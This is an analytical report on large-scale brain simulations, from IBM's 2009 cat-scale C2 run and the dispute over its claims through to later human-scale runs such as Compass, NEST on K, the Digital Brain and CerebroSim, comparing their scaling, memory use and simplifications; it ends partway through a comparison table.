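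C2's workload grew faster than its neuron count because the time step also became shorter. The first network needed 8 billion neuron updates per simulated second. The 1.6-billion-neuron network, with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, needed about 16 trillion, a 2,000-fold increase from only 200 times as many neurons. The growth in network size therefore understates the growth in computation, though it overstates how much of the progress came from better methods. Whether the added detail made the network behave like a cat's cortex became a public dispute.

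### Speed grew much less than size

The first run processed 5 billion synaptic events per second. At 1 Hz, the faster of the two networks on Dawn processed 9 trillion events in 83 seconds, or about 110 billion per second. Throughput thus rose about 21-fold, while the number of synapses rose almost 180-fold. The rest of the growth in size came from accepting a slower simulation, which at 1 Hz went from 10 times slower than real time to 83 times slower.

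Throughput also grew more slowly than the machines' peak speed. The Watson computer's peak was 92 trillion operations per second, so the 4,096 processors of the same type at Almaden would have had a peak of about 11.5 trillion. Modha puts Dawn's peak at 500 trillion, about 43 times as much. C2 therefore processed roughly half as many synaptic events per unit of peak speed in 2009 as in 2006.

Dividing the work among the processors shows where the time went.

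| Run | Synapses per processor | Seconds per simulated second, at 1 Hz | Synaptic events per processor per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | 12 million | 10 | 1.2 million |
| April 2007 | 13 million | 9 | 1.5 million |
| November 2009, probabilistic wiring | 61 million | 83 | 0.7 million |

Each processor on Dawn handled about four and a half times as many synapses as a processor at Watson, and processed them at half the rate. Together these two changes account for the ninefold increase in slowdown. The number of synapses per processor rose because the team filled the larger memory. Blue Gene/P had four times as much memory per processor as Blue Gene/L, but, by the peak speeds above, each processor was only about a fifth faster, so filling the memory made the simulation both bigger and slower. A network a quarter of the size would have recovered most of the speed.

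The rate per processor fell by half, probably because of both the more complicated synapses and the extra communication among more processors. The published totals do not separate these effects, so the drop is weak evidence that C2 itself had become less efficient.

### Weak and strong scaling

Computer scientists test a parallel program's weak scaling by enlarging the model and the machine together, and the running time should ideally stay the same. They test its strong scaling by running one fixed model on more processors, and doubling the processors should ideally halve the time. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues measured both on Dawn and reported "nearly perfect weak scaling and attractive strong scaling".

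The earlier runs are a rough check on the claim about weak scaling. Between December 2006 and April 2007, the number of processors rose eightfold while each kept about the same number of synapses, and the time needed per simulated second at 1 Hz fell from 10 seconds to 9. Changes to the program may explain the slight improvement, but the larger machine evidently did not slow the simulation.

Two runs in *Scaling, stability and synchronization in mouse-sized (and larger) cortical simulations* scaled less well. Both had 16 million synapses per processor. The first, the mouse-sized run, used 8,192 processors and had a slowdown of 34 at 4.95 Hz. The second used 16,384 processors and had a slowdown of 53 at 5 Hz. The slowdown therefore rose by 56% at nearly the same firing rate, where perfect weak scaling would have kept it level. This was not a clean test, because the team doubled the number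 of synapses per neuron and kept the number of neurons the same. But it suggests that the slowdown depends on how a network grows as well as how much it grows.

The load per processor was again almost identical on Shaheen and Dawn, at 60 million synapses. Modha gives the same range of slowdowns for both machines, 100 to 1,000, as expected with good weak scaling, but the range is so wide that their actual slowdowns could differ greatly.

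C2's growth relied on weak scaling, which a group needs to build bigger networks. Running an existing network faster takes strong scaling, which is more difficult because of the communication and waiting that already limited C2's speed. The team also could not test strong scaling over a wide range with its largest networks, because those networks effectively filled Dawn's memory and would not have fitted on half of the machine.

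Even with perfect strong scaling, the team would have needed 83 times as many processors, or about 12 million of the kind in Dawn, to eliminate the 83-fold slowdown at 1 Hz and run in real time. Each processor would then have held fewer than a million synapses, and communication would very likely have taken up most of the running time.

### How fast was the growth?

The decade time of an exponentially growing quantity is the number of years it takes to grow tenfold. C2's synapse count rose 177-fold in the 2.9 years between December 2006 and November 2009, which gives a decade time of 1.3 years. If we count only to the spring of 2009, when the team gained access to Dawn, the decade time is about 1.1 years. The decade time was about 2.2 years for C2's synaptic throughput and 3.7 to 3.9 years for the speed of the top supercomputers.

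The peak speed of the machines that C2 used rose 43-fold in 2.9 years. At the rate supercomputers were improving, it would have risen about sixfold. The remaining factor of about seven came from the team's move from a modest machine in its own laboratory to one of the most powerful in the world.

A group can move up to one of the fastest supercomputers only once. Vu wrote in 2009 that an exaflop, a quintillion operations per second, was a thousand times beyond the fastest supercomputers of the day, which puts those at about one petaflop. Dawn ran at half a petaflop, so switching to the fastest machine would have given C2 only about twice the speed. Further growth would then have to come from using less memory per synapse or from new supercomputers, which were improving much more slowly than C2 had grown. IBM's projection of a human-scale run in 2019 extrapolated that slower supercomputer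 trend, not C2's own growth.

C2's record was too short and uneven to extrapolate. Between the first two runs, its simulations grew at a rate that would multiply their size by ten in about four months. Between the second and third, the same growth would have taken nearly three years. The trend also depends on the starting point. Modha mentions that an IBM team simulated 512 neurons in 1956. From then until the 1.6 billion of 2009, the number of neurons grew tenfold about every eight years. A trend that starts with Izhikevich's 2005 run would show the largest simulations getting smaller. Sandberg and Bostrom plotted the sizes of about twenty simulations in 2008 and saw a rapid increase, but judged that they had too little data to estimate a reliable trend.

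Some entries in their survey also show why each point on such a curve needs checking. One is a company's 2003 claim of 20 billion neurons and 20 trillion synapses, which Sandberg and Bostrom mark as undocumented. The machine had one terabyte of memory, less than half a bit for each synapse, so it cannot have stored them individually. Another is a 2007 network by Johansson and Lansner, which had 200 billion synapses and ran 11 times slower than real time on 512 processors. It had four times as many synapses as C2's first network and ran at nearly the same speed on an eighth as many processors. But it used a different type of model and had only 1.6 million neurons, with 125,000 synapses for each. It would therefore rank well above C2's first run on a plot of synapses but well below it on a plot of neurons.

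## Did the 2009 simulation reproduce a cat's cortex?

The 2009 simulation did not reproduce a cat's cortex, and its makers did not claim that it did. Modha wrote that the network "exceeds the scale of cat cerebral cortex", which is a claim about size. That claim is true even by later counts of the cortex's neurons, since both simulated networks had several times as many. Only the larger network had more neurons than a cat's whole brain, and IBM's rounded figure of 1 billion is below the whole-brain count. *IBM Unveils a New Brain Simulator* (Adee, 2009) nevertheless reported that the simulation had more neurons and synapses than a cat's brain.

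### From the announcement to the headlines

Many journalists dropped the word "scale", which had limited the claim. The headlines included CRN's *IBM Simulates A Cat's Brain* (2009) and The Register's *IBM lab builds computerized cat brain* (2009). VentureBeat (2009) wrote that the computer's intelligence approached a cat's. UPI (2009) did not mention the cat and reported a simulation of the human brain "and its approximately 1 billion spiking neurons", about 1% of the number in a human brain. Discover's *IBM's Billion Neuron Simulation Can Match a Cat's Brainpower* attributed the result to BlueMatter, a separate IBM program that maps long-range fibres in the human brain from scans.

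IBM was partly responsible for the impression that the simulation reproduced a cat's cortex. In its press release, IBM (2009) announced "the first near real-time cortical simulation of the brain" to exceed the scale of a cat's cortex. It presented the work as progress towards a computer that "simulates and emulates" the brain's abilities, including perception and cognition. VentureBeat changed "near real-time" to "near-instantaneous".

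Dawn took 500 seconds to simulate 5 seconds of activity, according to Adee, which is 100 times slower than real time. Modha gave a range of 100 to 1,000 times slower, and at the slow end the same 5 seconds would have taken 83 minutes. "Near real-time" is defensible only by comparison with earlier work, such as the Stockholm group's simulation, which ran almost 6,000 times slower than real time. On the day of the press release, Modha himself wrote that faster supercomputers would make it possible to approach real time.

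Modha was also more careful than the press release in other ways. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), he corrected every journalist who interviewed him, saying that it was a cat-scale simulation, not a cat brain. The Register's article, though not its headline, mentioned the slowdown and Modha's view that making a system behave like a cat was not the aim.

### A generic piece of cortex

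In 2009, C2 still modeled each neuron as a point, with synapses that had four types of channel and a learning rule. The more realistic of its two networks was wired using statistics on cat cortex. Such statistics describe, for example, the share of its synapses that a type of cell receives from each layer. A program can give every model cell of that type roughly the right share and choose the individual partners at random. The result resembles cat cortex on average, but it contains nothing that a particular cat has learned, because it doesn't copy any cat's individual connections.

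The model also lacked the cortex's division into areas with different jobs. Modha wrote that the team was still working on dividing its cortex into areas such as the visual and motor cortex, and on adding the long-range connections between them. The team was also bringing in human data from BlueMatter for its work on wiring. So the network did not model any one animal, and its builders did not intend to restrict it to one species.

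The team acknowledged some of these limits in the paper. Weird Things' sceptical blog post *ok, so maybe it's not exactly the cat's meow…* (2009) points to a passage where the team conceded that the model lacked the intricate details of a cortex and that its connections were a best estimate.

### Comparison with recordings

The team checked the model's activity using counterparts of four laboratory techniques. Electroencephalography records the combined activity of many neurons from the scalp, and local field potentials are recorded by an electrode in the tissue. Voltage-sensitive dyes show activity across the cortex's surface. Intracellular recording tracks the voltage inside one cell. A simulation can provide all four measurements at once and cover every neuron, which no experimenter can do in an animal.

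Modha reported two similarities with living brains. After a stimulus, activity spread within and between groups of neurons in a pattern "remarkably similar" to the one in animal experiments. In other runs, the network alternated between active and quiet periods, as a brain often does during sleep or quiet waking.

These similarities are weak evidence that the network worked like a cat's cortex. Modha's account gives no measure of how close the match was. The team had built the layers and their connections from measurements of real cortex, so activity was likely to take similar routes through them. Many networks of excitatory and inhibitory neurons can also alternate between activity and quiet. A second run with scrambled connections could have shown whether the cat's wiring mattered to either result, but Modha describes no such control.

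*A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex* presents a later model that covers only the area of cortex that first processes signals from the eyes. The researchers required it to satisfy many anatomical, statistical and functional constraints at once, under a wide range of visual input, and compared its spontaneous activity quantitatively with experimental measurements. Although it represents much less of the brain than IBM's model, there is much better evidence that it resembles the part it represents.

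### Learning and behaviour

The 2009 results do not show that the network learned anything. Its synapses changed strength, but learning would require those changes to improve a later response. IBM released a film of one run in which activity spread through the simulated cortex from a stimulus shaped like the company's logo, but Modha cautioned that the network was "NOT learning the IBM logo". Adee mentions a 5-second run, which would also have left little time for learning.

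The team did not test behaviour, and the model had no body. Modha wrote that "the cat (-scale simulation) does not chase the rat", and explained that neuroscientists could not yet say how to wire up a cognitive system. He told Adee that the next step was to demonstrate brainlike perception, decision-making, planning and navigation in virtual environments.

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski examined the dispute over the simulation in Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*. He noted that the model had no sensory input or motor output and lacked the cerebellum, the spinal cord and the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. In his judgment, its activity resembled sleep rhythms or epilepsy far more closely than cat behaviour. IBM had counted the sleep-like rhythms as a success, and the cortex does produce such rhythms, but nobody had shown that the model could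 do anything comparable to a cat waking up and hunting.

### Markram's letter

Within a week of the announcement, Henry Markram accused Modha of deceiving the public. Markram, a neuroscientist at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland, led Blue Brain, a project to simulate brain tissue with much more detailed neurons. He made the accusation in a letter to Bernard Meyerson, IBM's chief technology officer, and sent copies to reporters. *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* (Burt, 2009) reported that he also called the work a "hoax" and a "PR stunt".

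Markram's rivalry with Modha is a good reason to check his accusations, though it does not make them false. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, recounts that IBM and EPFL started Blue Brain together in 2005 to show off IBM's Blue Gene/L. The relationship soured when Modha started a competing project inside IBM. Markram also had a claim of his own to defend, having promised earlier in 2009 to simulate a human brain within ten years.

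The main scientific objection in Markram's letter, which jbenet (2012) reposted in full, is that C2's neurons were points without branches or detailed ion channels. This is accurate, but Modha had described them in much the same way. Markram exaggerated when he wrote that they used the simplest equation imaginable, because they could imitate many more firing patterns than the simplest common model. He also gave no basis for his claim that 99.999% of the brain was missing.

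The objection identifies detail that the model lacks, but it doesn't establish how much that detail affects what the network can do. The argument for simple neurons is that cells in the cortex communicate mainly through spikes, so a model that sends the right spikes at the right times may not need branches. Seung writes that even a cruder model, in which a neuron adds up weighted inputs and fires if the total is high enough, approximates many neurons well but fails badly for some. When Markram later sought support for a larger project, many neuroscientists found his approach "grotesquely cumbersome and over-detailed", according to Scientific American's *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism*.

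Markram also called C2's use of the learning rule a joke. He was qualified to judge it, as one of the first to study systematically how the timing of spikes changes synapses, but he did not explain what was wrong with IBM's version. A better-supported criticism is that IBM did not demonstrate any learning.

He next complained that such simulations had existed for decades and that the only advance was access to a big computer. He was largely right about the computer, since most of C2's growth from 2006 to 2009 came from larger machines. He was less fair when he equated C2 with ordinary artificial neural networks, whose units usually pass on numbers rather than timed spikes. Seung ranks C2's neurons as less realistic than Blue Brain's but more realistic than the weighted-sum model.

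Markram also claimed that most simulators for parallel machines could have done the same run, and he named several, but his letter cites no run of that size. His own group's benchmark tests had used tens of millions of points, at least ten times fewer than C2's 900 million neurons. C2's network also filled Dawn's memory, so a program that stored synapses less compactly could not have run it.

Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University, doubted that other simulators could handle 147,000 processors or 144 terabytes of memory. He told IEEE Spectrum that he was impressed by how evenly C2 spread the work, with a deviation of only 0.3% between processors. His university was a subcontractor to two companies competing with IBM in the same DARPA programme, so he had no obvious reason to flatter IBM.

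The letter's fourth point was that the simulation was "light years away" from a cat's brain and not even close to an ant's in complexity. The comparison with an ant is wrong if complexity means the number of neurons, but Markram was right if it means what the system can do, because an ant finds food and avoids danger and C2's network did neither. This criticism also applied to Blue Brain, as Sejnowski found that neither project's simulations had senses or movement.

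Markram added that no qualified neuroscientist would agree that the simulation was close to a cat's brain, but Jim Olds, a neuroscientist who directed an institute at George Mason University, had come close to saying so. He told Adee that each neuron was "a faithful reproduction of what we now know about neurons" and that researchers could test hypotheses on an accurate replica of the brain. This praise was mistaken, because the model left out branches and ion channels that neuroscientists knew a great deal about. A week or so later, Olds told IEEE Spectrum that neuroscience lacked a theory of which parts of the brain a model must reproduce to produce cognition. Without such a theory, nobody could have known that C2's network was an accurate replica.

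Markram's last point was that Modha misused the term "reverse engineering" and had taken the series of mouse, rat and cat from Blue Brain for publicity. Modha did describe reverse engineering the brain as the way to engineer a mind, but he presented it as a long-term goal. The 2009 model combined known features of the cortex and did not show how they produce thought. The animal names accurately described the networks' sizes but were easily misunderstood. Markram offered no evidence that Modha had borrowed them, and IBM's project had its own purpose, to help design brainlike chips.

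The accusation that the simulation was a hoax is wrong. The team ran it on a government laboratory's computer and disclosed its main simplifications. Markram's complaint that the public had been misled is stronger, but the evidence for it is in the headlines and IBM's press release, and "near real-time" was IBM's own phrase.

### The Gordon Bell Prize

Markram was also astonished that the work had won the Gordon Bell Prize, which the Association for Computing Machinery gives for outstanding achievement in high-performance computing. According to IEEE Spectrum, the prize is meant to track the progress of parallel computing, with an emphasis on new ways of applying it to science. The judges can also make special awards for work such as innovative techniques, and C2 won one of these for techniques that, in Vu's words, brought "new levels of performance on a real application".

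None of these criteria concerns how closely a network matches an animal's brain. The prize is evidence against Markram's claim that the software contained nothing new, but it isn't evidence that the wiring was right or that the activity amounted to perception. C2 would have been the same computing achievement if biologists had later found the statistics on cat cortex to be wrong. Andreas Andreou, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University, was generally sceptical of efforts to reverse engineer the brain, but he told Adee that the simulation was "quite good" because it provided data for designing specialised processors.

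Brain simulation lacked the kind of established measure of success that supercomputing had. Seung saw this as a potentially fatal flaw in Markram's research too. He wrote that the letter "cast doubt on the whole enterprise", because anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim the result is like a brain. He considered testing whether people could tell a simulation from the original, but thought this would be useful only once the two were already similar. Researchers also had no simpler success to learn from. As of 2009, according to IEEE Spectrum, nobody had simulated even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water.

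## How did later simulations reach the neuron count of a human brain?

Three years after the cat-scale runs, IBM's group simulated more neurons than a human brain has. Larger computers accounted for part of the increase, but more of it came from giving each neuron fewer synapses, about 260 compared with 5,500 to 10,000 in C2's 2009 networks. The groups that later simulated 86 billion neurons also cut back on synapses. The largest runs that stored thousands of synapses per neuron, with a separate strength for each synapse, had fewer than 2 billion neurons.

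### A simulator for a chip

IBM reached the neuron count of a human brain with Compass, a program it wrote to simulate its TrueNorth chip. The company was designing TrueNorth, a low-power chip with simple electronic neurons, under DARPA's SyNAPSE programme, and its engineers wanted to test designs and applications before the hardware existed. Preissl and colleagues write that they intended Compass to approximate some of the brain's functions, not to model the brain.

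TrueNorth consists of many identical cores. Each core has 256 neurons and 256 input lines, with a synapse wherever a line crosses a neuron. Each synapse is a single bit, on or off. Compass advances in steps of 1 millisecond and checks every line at each step for spikes that are due. When a line has a spike, every neuron whose synapse on that line is on changes its voltage by an amount that depends on the type of line, so the synapse has no finely graded strength of its own. A neuron whose voltage passes the threshold fires and sends its spike to one line on one core, which can be anywhere in the network.

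A neuron can therefore reach at most 256 others, all on a single core. This saves communication as well as memory. A spike in C2's mouse-sized network might have to travel to 100 groups of neurons, while a spike in Compass goes to only one core.

IBM's synapse counts include switches that are off. A core has 65,536 switches, and multiplying that by the 2.084 billion cores in the largest run gives the 137 trillion synapses that Wong and colleagues report. The number of working connections cannot have been higher and was probably lower.

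The first large run used a Blue Gene/Q computer at IBM's site in Rochester, Minnesota, with 262,144 processors and 256 terabytes of memory. The simulated network had 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses. Its neurons fired at 8.1 Hz on average, and the simulation ran 388 times slower than real time. The team based the wiring on a database of anatomical studies of the macaque monkey. The network had 77 brain regions, sized roughly in proportion to the monkey's, and the team spread the long-range connections as widely as it could to test the simulator's communication. The network had more neurons than a human cortex but was laid out like a monkey's brain, and Preissl and colleagues put its synapse count at only 8% of the human cortex's.

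Later in 2012 the team moved to Sequoia, a Blue Gene/Q at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 1.57 million processor cores and 1.5 petabytes of memory, and ran the simulation with 530 billion neurons. At one bit each, the simulation's 137 trillion synapses would fill about 17 terabytes, roughly 1% of the memory. C2 needed about 17 bytes per synapse. At that size, Sequoia had room for about 88 trillion synapses, enough for 9 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each. That is a little under half of IBM's figure for the number of neurons in the human cortex.

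DARPA's long-term target was a machine with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. IBM's simulation on Sequoia exceeded the synapse target, but it used 53 times as many neurons as DARPA had specified because each neuron had about a fortieth of the intended synapses.

The Sequoia run was also four times slower than the one at Rochester, with the slowdown relative to real time rising from 388 to 1,542. Each node simulated about 29% more cores than before, which by itself should have raised the slowdown to only about 500. The larger number of nodes should have made little difference, because Wong and colleagues report near-perfect weak scaling. More active neurons could account for the rest, but the team gave no firing rate for Sequoia.

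Real-time speed required a much smaller network. On 16,384 processors of the older Blue Gene/P, Compass could simulate 81,000 cores, or about 21 million neurons, in real time at 10 Hz.

### Random wiring on the K computer

In 2013 a Japanese, German and Norwegian collaboration used the entire K computer in Kobe to simulate a network of 1.86 billion neurons. RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013) called it the largest general neuronal network simulation to date, although IBM had already simulated almost 300 times as many neurons with Compass. The word "general" matters because the collaboration used NEST, a free, open-source simulator that runs neuroscientists' own models on anything from a laptop to a supercomputer. Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues (2014), in *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers*, compared the run with C2's 1.6 billion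 neurons and did not mention Compass among earlier records.

Each neuron in the K run received 6,000 synapses. The program stored the strength of every synapse to high precision, and the strengths of those between excitatory neurons could change through spike-timing-dependent plasticity. The leaky integrate-and-fire neurons fired 4.5 times a second, and the program updated them every 0.1 milliseconds. One second of activity took 2,482 seconds to compute, or about 41 minutes.

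The network had no brain areas, and any neuron could connect to any other with equal probability. This was unrealistic for a brain, but it made the simulation a hard test of the software. Each of the roughly 660,000 processor cores held about 2,800 neurons and 17 million synapses. Nearly all of those synapses came from different sending neurons, because each neuron's 6,000 targets were scattered at random and few of them shared a core. Earlier versions of NEST stored a list of local targets for each sending neuron, each with a fixed overhead. On K, almost every list would have had just one entry, so the overhead would have applied to almost every synapse.

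Kunkel and colleagues designed a list that takes up almost no memory when it has only one entry. They also shortened the records to 16 bytes for a fixed synapse and 24 for one whose strength can change. On large machines, the new version needed less than a third of the old one's memory for the same network. The run still used 1.07 petabytes, or 96 bytes per synapse, more than five times as much as C2 had needed. C2's networks had a modular structure that let one record serve many connections, which isn't possible with random wiring.

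K was also slower than its peak arithmetic speed would suggest. It processed about 20 billion synaptic events per second, while C2 had managed about 110 billion in 2009 on a machine with less than a twentieth of K's peak speed. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the faster of C2's networks used a time step ten times longer. But Kunkel and colleagues explain that most of the work is fetching scattered records from memory. Peak speed does not measure memory access, which had probably held back C2 too.

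The team said its aim was to provide the technology, not to learn anything about the brain. It also noted that learning takes minutes to hours of simulated time. At the speed of the K run, simulating one hour of activity would take 103 days.

NEST's next obstacle was communication. NEST sent each spike to every node of the machine, and each node then checked whether it held any of the spike's targets. This check required each node to store at least one bit for every neuron in the network. That takes 0.23 gigabytes for 1.86 billion neurons, but would take almost 11 gigabytes for 86 billion, which is two-thirds of the memory of one of K's nodes, before counting any synapses.

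Jordan, Ippen and colleagues (2018) removed the table in *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code*. The sending side instead records where each neuron's targets are, and spikes go only to the nodes that need them, so memory use per node no longer depends on the size of the whole network. They demonstrated the method on K with 1.51 billion neurons and 16.8 trillion synapses, about 11,250 per neuron. That is fewer neurons than in 2013 but 50% more synapses, and the network could have grown by 20% before it filled the memory.

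The change also made simulations faster on the same machine. Simulating one second of activity in a network of 0.52 billion neurons and 5.8 trillion synapses had taken 28.5 minutes on JUQUEEN, a supercomputer in Jülich, according to JARA's *Ready for Exascale*. With the new software it took 5.2 minutes.

### A human-scale cerebellum

K also ran a model of most of the brain's neurons, though not most of its synapses. *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* (2020) describes this model of the cerebellum, which has 69 billion neurons. The same machine could fit only about 2 billion of NEST's cortex-like neurons.

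The difference comes from the cerebellum's anatomy. Most of its neurons are granule cells, which each receive only a few inputs. K's 1.26 petabytes of memory, divided among 69 billion neurons, come to about 18 kilobytes each. At 16 bytes per synapse, that allows at most 1,100 synapses per neuron, a tenth of what Jordan's group gave its neurons. This is too few for a network like the cortex but enough for one like the cerebellum.

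The group wrote its own simulator, MONET, to suit this anatomy. The cerebellum's cortex is a sheet with three layers, and MONET divides it into tiles and assigns each tile to a processor. Neighbouring neurons then usually share a processor, so spikes that travel a short distance need not cross the machine. NEST instead assigns neurons to processors in turn. This balances the load well for any network but ignores which neurons are close together.

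### 86 billion neurons on graphics processors

Wenlian Lu and colleagues published the first of the recent simulations with as many neurons as a human brain in December 2024. Their model, the Digital Brain, had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 560 synapses per neuron. It ran on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many similar calculations at once.

In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, Wang and Aimone (2024) identify communication as the critical problem Lu's group had to solve. GPUs update neurons quickly, but spikes have to travel between thousands of GPUs. The program connected GPUs directly within a local group and used a bridge node to collect and pass on traffic between groups. This reduced network congestion because the traffic used far fewer separate routes. The program also overlapped sending, computing and receiving, so processors spent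 less time waiting.

The Digital Brain's neurons were simple and all of one kind, although real neurons vary widely. According to *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), it also did not store information about individual synapses. Unlike IBM with Compass, however, Lu's group compared its model with a living brain. The researchers fitted the simulation to functional MRI scans, which track neural activity indirectly through blood oxygen, and compared the brain at rest with its responses in a visual task. Wang and Aimone consider it the first simulation of this size to combine measured biological constraints with a cognitive task, but add that such experiments "paint the brain in broad strokes". A scan averages over huge numbers of neurons, so very different networks could produce the same average.

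The Digital Brain had 47.8 trillion synapses, but what share of the human total that represents depends on the estimate used. Wang and Aimone write that the model had roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses, yet they also put the brain's total at about a quadrillion, which would make the share about a twentieth. Feng's group uses a total of 100 trillion for CerebroSim, which would make it almost half. The brain's neuron count is much more certain, which is one reason announcements tend to lead with it.

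### An estimate for JUPITER

The team behind NEST has also moved to GPUs, but still simulates individual synapses. In late 2025, Golosio and colleagues estimated that their software could reach 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, a new European supercomputer. This would be a human-scale cortex with every synapse in memory. The largest network they actually simulated had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, about 90 times fewer neurons and 40 times fewer synapses than the estimate. Its neurons fired at around 8 Hz, and it ran on 1,024 GPUs of Italy's Leonardo supercomputer, whose rules prevented a larger run.

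The group used dry runs to estimate what simulations on larger machines would need. Each processor in NEST's GPU version builds its own part of the network without communicating with the others, so four processors can each build the share they would have in a machine with, say, 16,000. The researchers then measure how much memory each share needs and how long it takes to build. For networks small enough to simulate in full, the dry-run estimates were close to the real figures at the settings that use the least GPU memory. At other settings, the real runs needed more memory than estimated.

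A dry run cannot measure speed because no spikes arrive from the missing processors. The JUPITER figure is therefore evidence that such a network would fit on the machine, but it does not show how much slower than real time the network would run.

The estimate also describes a sparser network than the one the group tested. Each neuron in the tests received 11,250 synapses, but 100 trillion synapses spread over 20 billion neurons would give each only 5,000. At the tested ratio, 100 trillion synapses are enough for only about 9 billion neurons. The figures are round and perhaps intended only as orders of magnitude, but the difference determines whether the result counts as half a human cortex or a whole one.

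### CerebroSim on LineShine

CerebroSim, from September 2026, has the same 86 billion neurons as the Digital Brain but more than twice as many synapses. Feng and colleagues ran it on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, with 11.2 million processor cores. They put 16 billion neurons in the cortex and 70 billion in the rest of the brain, including the cerebellum, and divided them among about 20,000 small blocks of tissue. The neurons received random background input as well as signals from one another.

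Spikes are difficult for a supercomputer's network to handle. The average message in CerebroSim was 357 bytes long, but the machine's links work efficiently only with packets of several thousand bytes. Each process also had to reach about 19,000 others on average. CerebroSim therefore sends messages through relays, which combine everything going in the same direction into larger packets. Because spikes in the model reach their targets after an average delay of about 75 steps, the program can also wait to send them until the network has spare capacity. These methods made the whole simulation 59% to 262% faster than it was with standard communication routines.

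In the main simulation, the group enlarged the network along with the machine, and computation alone took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds at every size from 144 to 18,432 nodes. Communication that did not overlap with computation added more time as the machine grew, and weak-scaling efficiency fell to 91% at full size. The paper does not state how much brain activity the run covered, so the slowdown cannot be calculated from these times. If the run simulated one second, CerebroSim was at least 2,867 times slower than real time, which is slower than NEST on K. If it simulated ten seconds, it was at least 287 times slower than real time.

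The time step is also missing, but it was probably 0.1 milliseconds. The delays average 76 steps and go up to 354. Steps of 0.1 milliseconds would make the average delay 7.6 milliseconds, which is reasonable for signals crossing a brain, while steps of 1 millisecond would make it 76 milliseconds, which seems too long. Knowing the step does not help establish the simulation's speed, however, without a simulated duration and a firing rate.

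CerebroSim sustained 24.44 quadrillion operations per second in the full run, about 1% of the nodes' combined peak of about 2.2 quintillion. As with NEST on K, delivering spikes consisted mainly of moving data.

CerebroSim's 100 trillion synapses and 86 billion neurons work out to about 1,160 synapses per neuron, compared with 10,000 in the second of C2's 2009 networks. CerebroSim therefore had almost 100 times as many neurons as that network but only 11 times as many synapses. At C2's ratio, it would have needed 860 trillion synapses, or could have had only 10 billion neurons. The lower ratio is consistent with the usual estimates for a whole brain, which average around a thousand synapses per neuron. C2 modelled cortex, whose neurons have thousands of synapses each, while most neurons in a whole brain are the cerebellum's sparsely connected granule cells.

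### How to avoid storing a synapse

Feng and colleagues designed CerebroSim so that it could regenerate synapses instead of storing them. Izhikevich had used the same idea in 2005. A pseudo-random generator repeatedly applies a fixed rule, starting from a number called a seed, to produce numbers that look random. The method works because the same seed always gives the same numbers.

A toy rule might multiply a number by 5, add 3, divide by 16 and keep the remainder. Applied repeatedly from a seed of 7, it produces 6, then 1, then 8. A program could use this to connect neuron 7 to neurons 6, 1 and 8. An ordinary simulator would run the rule once, while building the network, and store the three targets. A simulator that regenerates synapses instead reruns the rule from 7 every time neuron 7 fires, delivers the spike to neurons 6, 1 and 8, and then discards the list.

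CerebroSim does this on a larger scale. The modeller describes the connections between two populations of neurons in a few numbers, such as the probability of a connection and the average and spread of connection strengths. When a spike arrives, the receiving process combines the number of the neuron that fired with several others, including one that identifies the pair of populations and a seed for the whole simulation, to make a seed for that neuron's synapses. The generator uses this seed to produce targets, strengths and delays that fit the modeller's description. The program then delivers the spike, without ever having to store the synapses permanently in memory.

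The process still needs an index of which neurons have targets on it and which descriptions apply to them. Let N be the number of neurons in the network, α the fraction of them with at least one target on a given process, and E the number of synapses on that process. Storing the synapses takes memory that grows in proportion to αN + E. Regenerating them removes the E term, so memory grows in proportion to αN.

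Feng's group measured the memory savings on 144 nodes with 0.78% of the brain's regions. Dropping index entries for neurons with no local targets reduced memory use to 65.0% of the original figure, and regenerating the synapses as well reduced it to 21.8%. The computer must then generate the numbers again for every spike, but the group wrote a very fast generator for LineShine's processors and found the effect on running time negligible. Both percentages come from this small part of the network, so the saving for a whole brain could be somewhat different.

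LineShine may not have needed regeneration to fit 100 trillion synapses in memory. They would take up 1.6 petabytes at the 16 bytes NEST uses for a fixed synapse, and the nodes in the full run have more than 10 petabytes in total. The memory saving matters more for smaller machines and for the fast memory next to the processors, since those nodes have only about 1.2 petabytes of it.

Regeneration suits random wiring that never changes. With learning, a synapse that had grown stronger would return to its original strength the next time its neuron fired. The program could store the changes separately, but if most synapses learn, it ends up storing data for most of them. Feng and colleagues' model avoids this problem because its synapses never change.

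The method can't be used for a connectome, a map of the actual connections in a particular brain, for a different reason, which is that no seed would reproduce it. A 64-bit seed can take 2⁶⁴ values, so a given rule can generate at most 2⁶⁴ networks. Nine neurons already have 72 possible one-way connections among them, which gives 2⁷² possible wirings, more than the number of seeds. For 86 billion neurons, the chance that any seed produces one person's wiring is effectively zero, so the program would have to store the map. Identifying one target among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so 100 trillion synapses would need around 460 terabytes, not counting their strengths. Today's largest machines have that much memory, but storing the map would lose the memory savings from regenerating connections.

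### Do these runs form one growth curve?

The table lists the runs that model a cortex, a whole brain or IBM's chip. A dash means the accounts cited above give no figure in their text.

| Run | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Firing rate | Slowdown | Main simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass, 2012 | Blue Gene/Q, Rochester | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 256 | 8.1 Hz | 388 | One-bit synapses |
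| Compass, 2012 | Sequoia | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 256 | – | 1,542 | One-bit synapses |
| NEST, 2013 | K | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 6,000 | 4.5 Hz | 2,482 | Random wiring, no brain areas |
| NEST, 2018 | K | 1.51 billion | 16.8 trillion | 11,250 | – | – | Random wiring, no brain areas |
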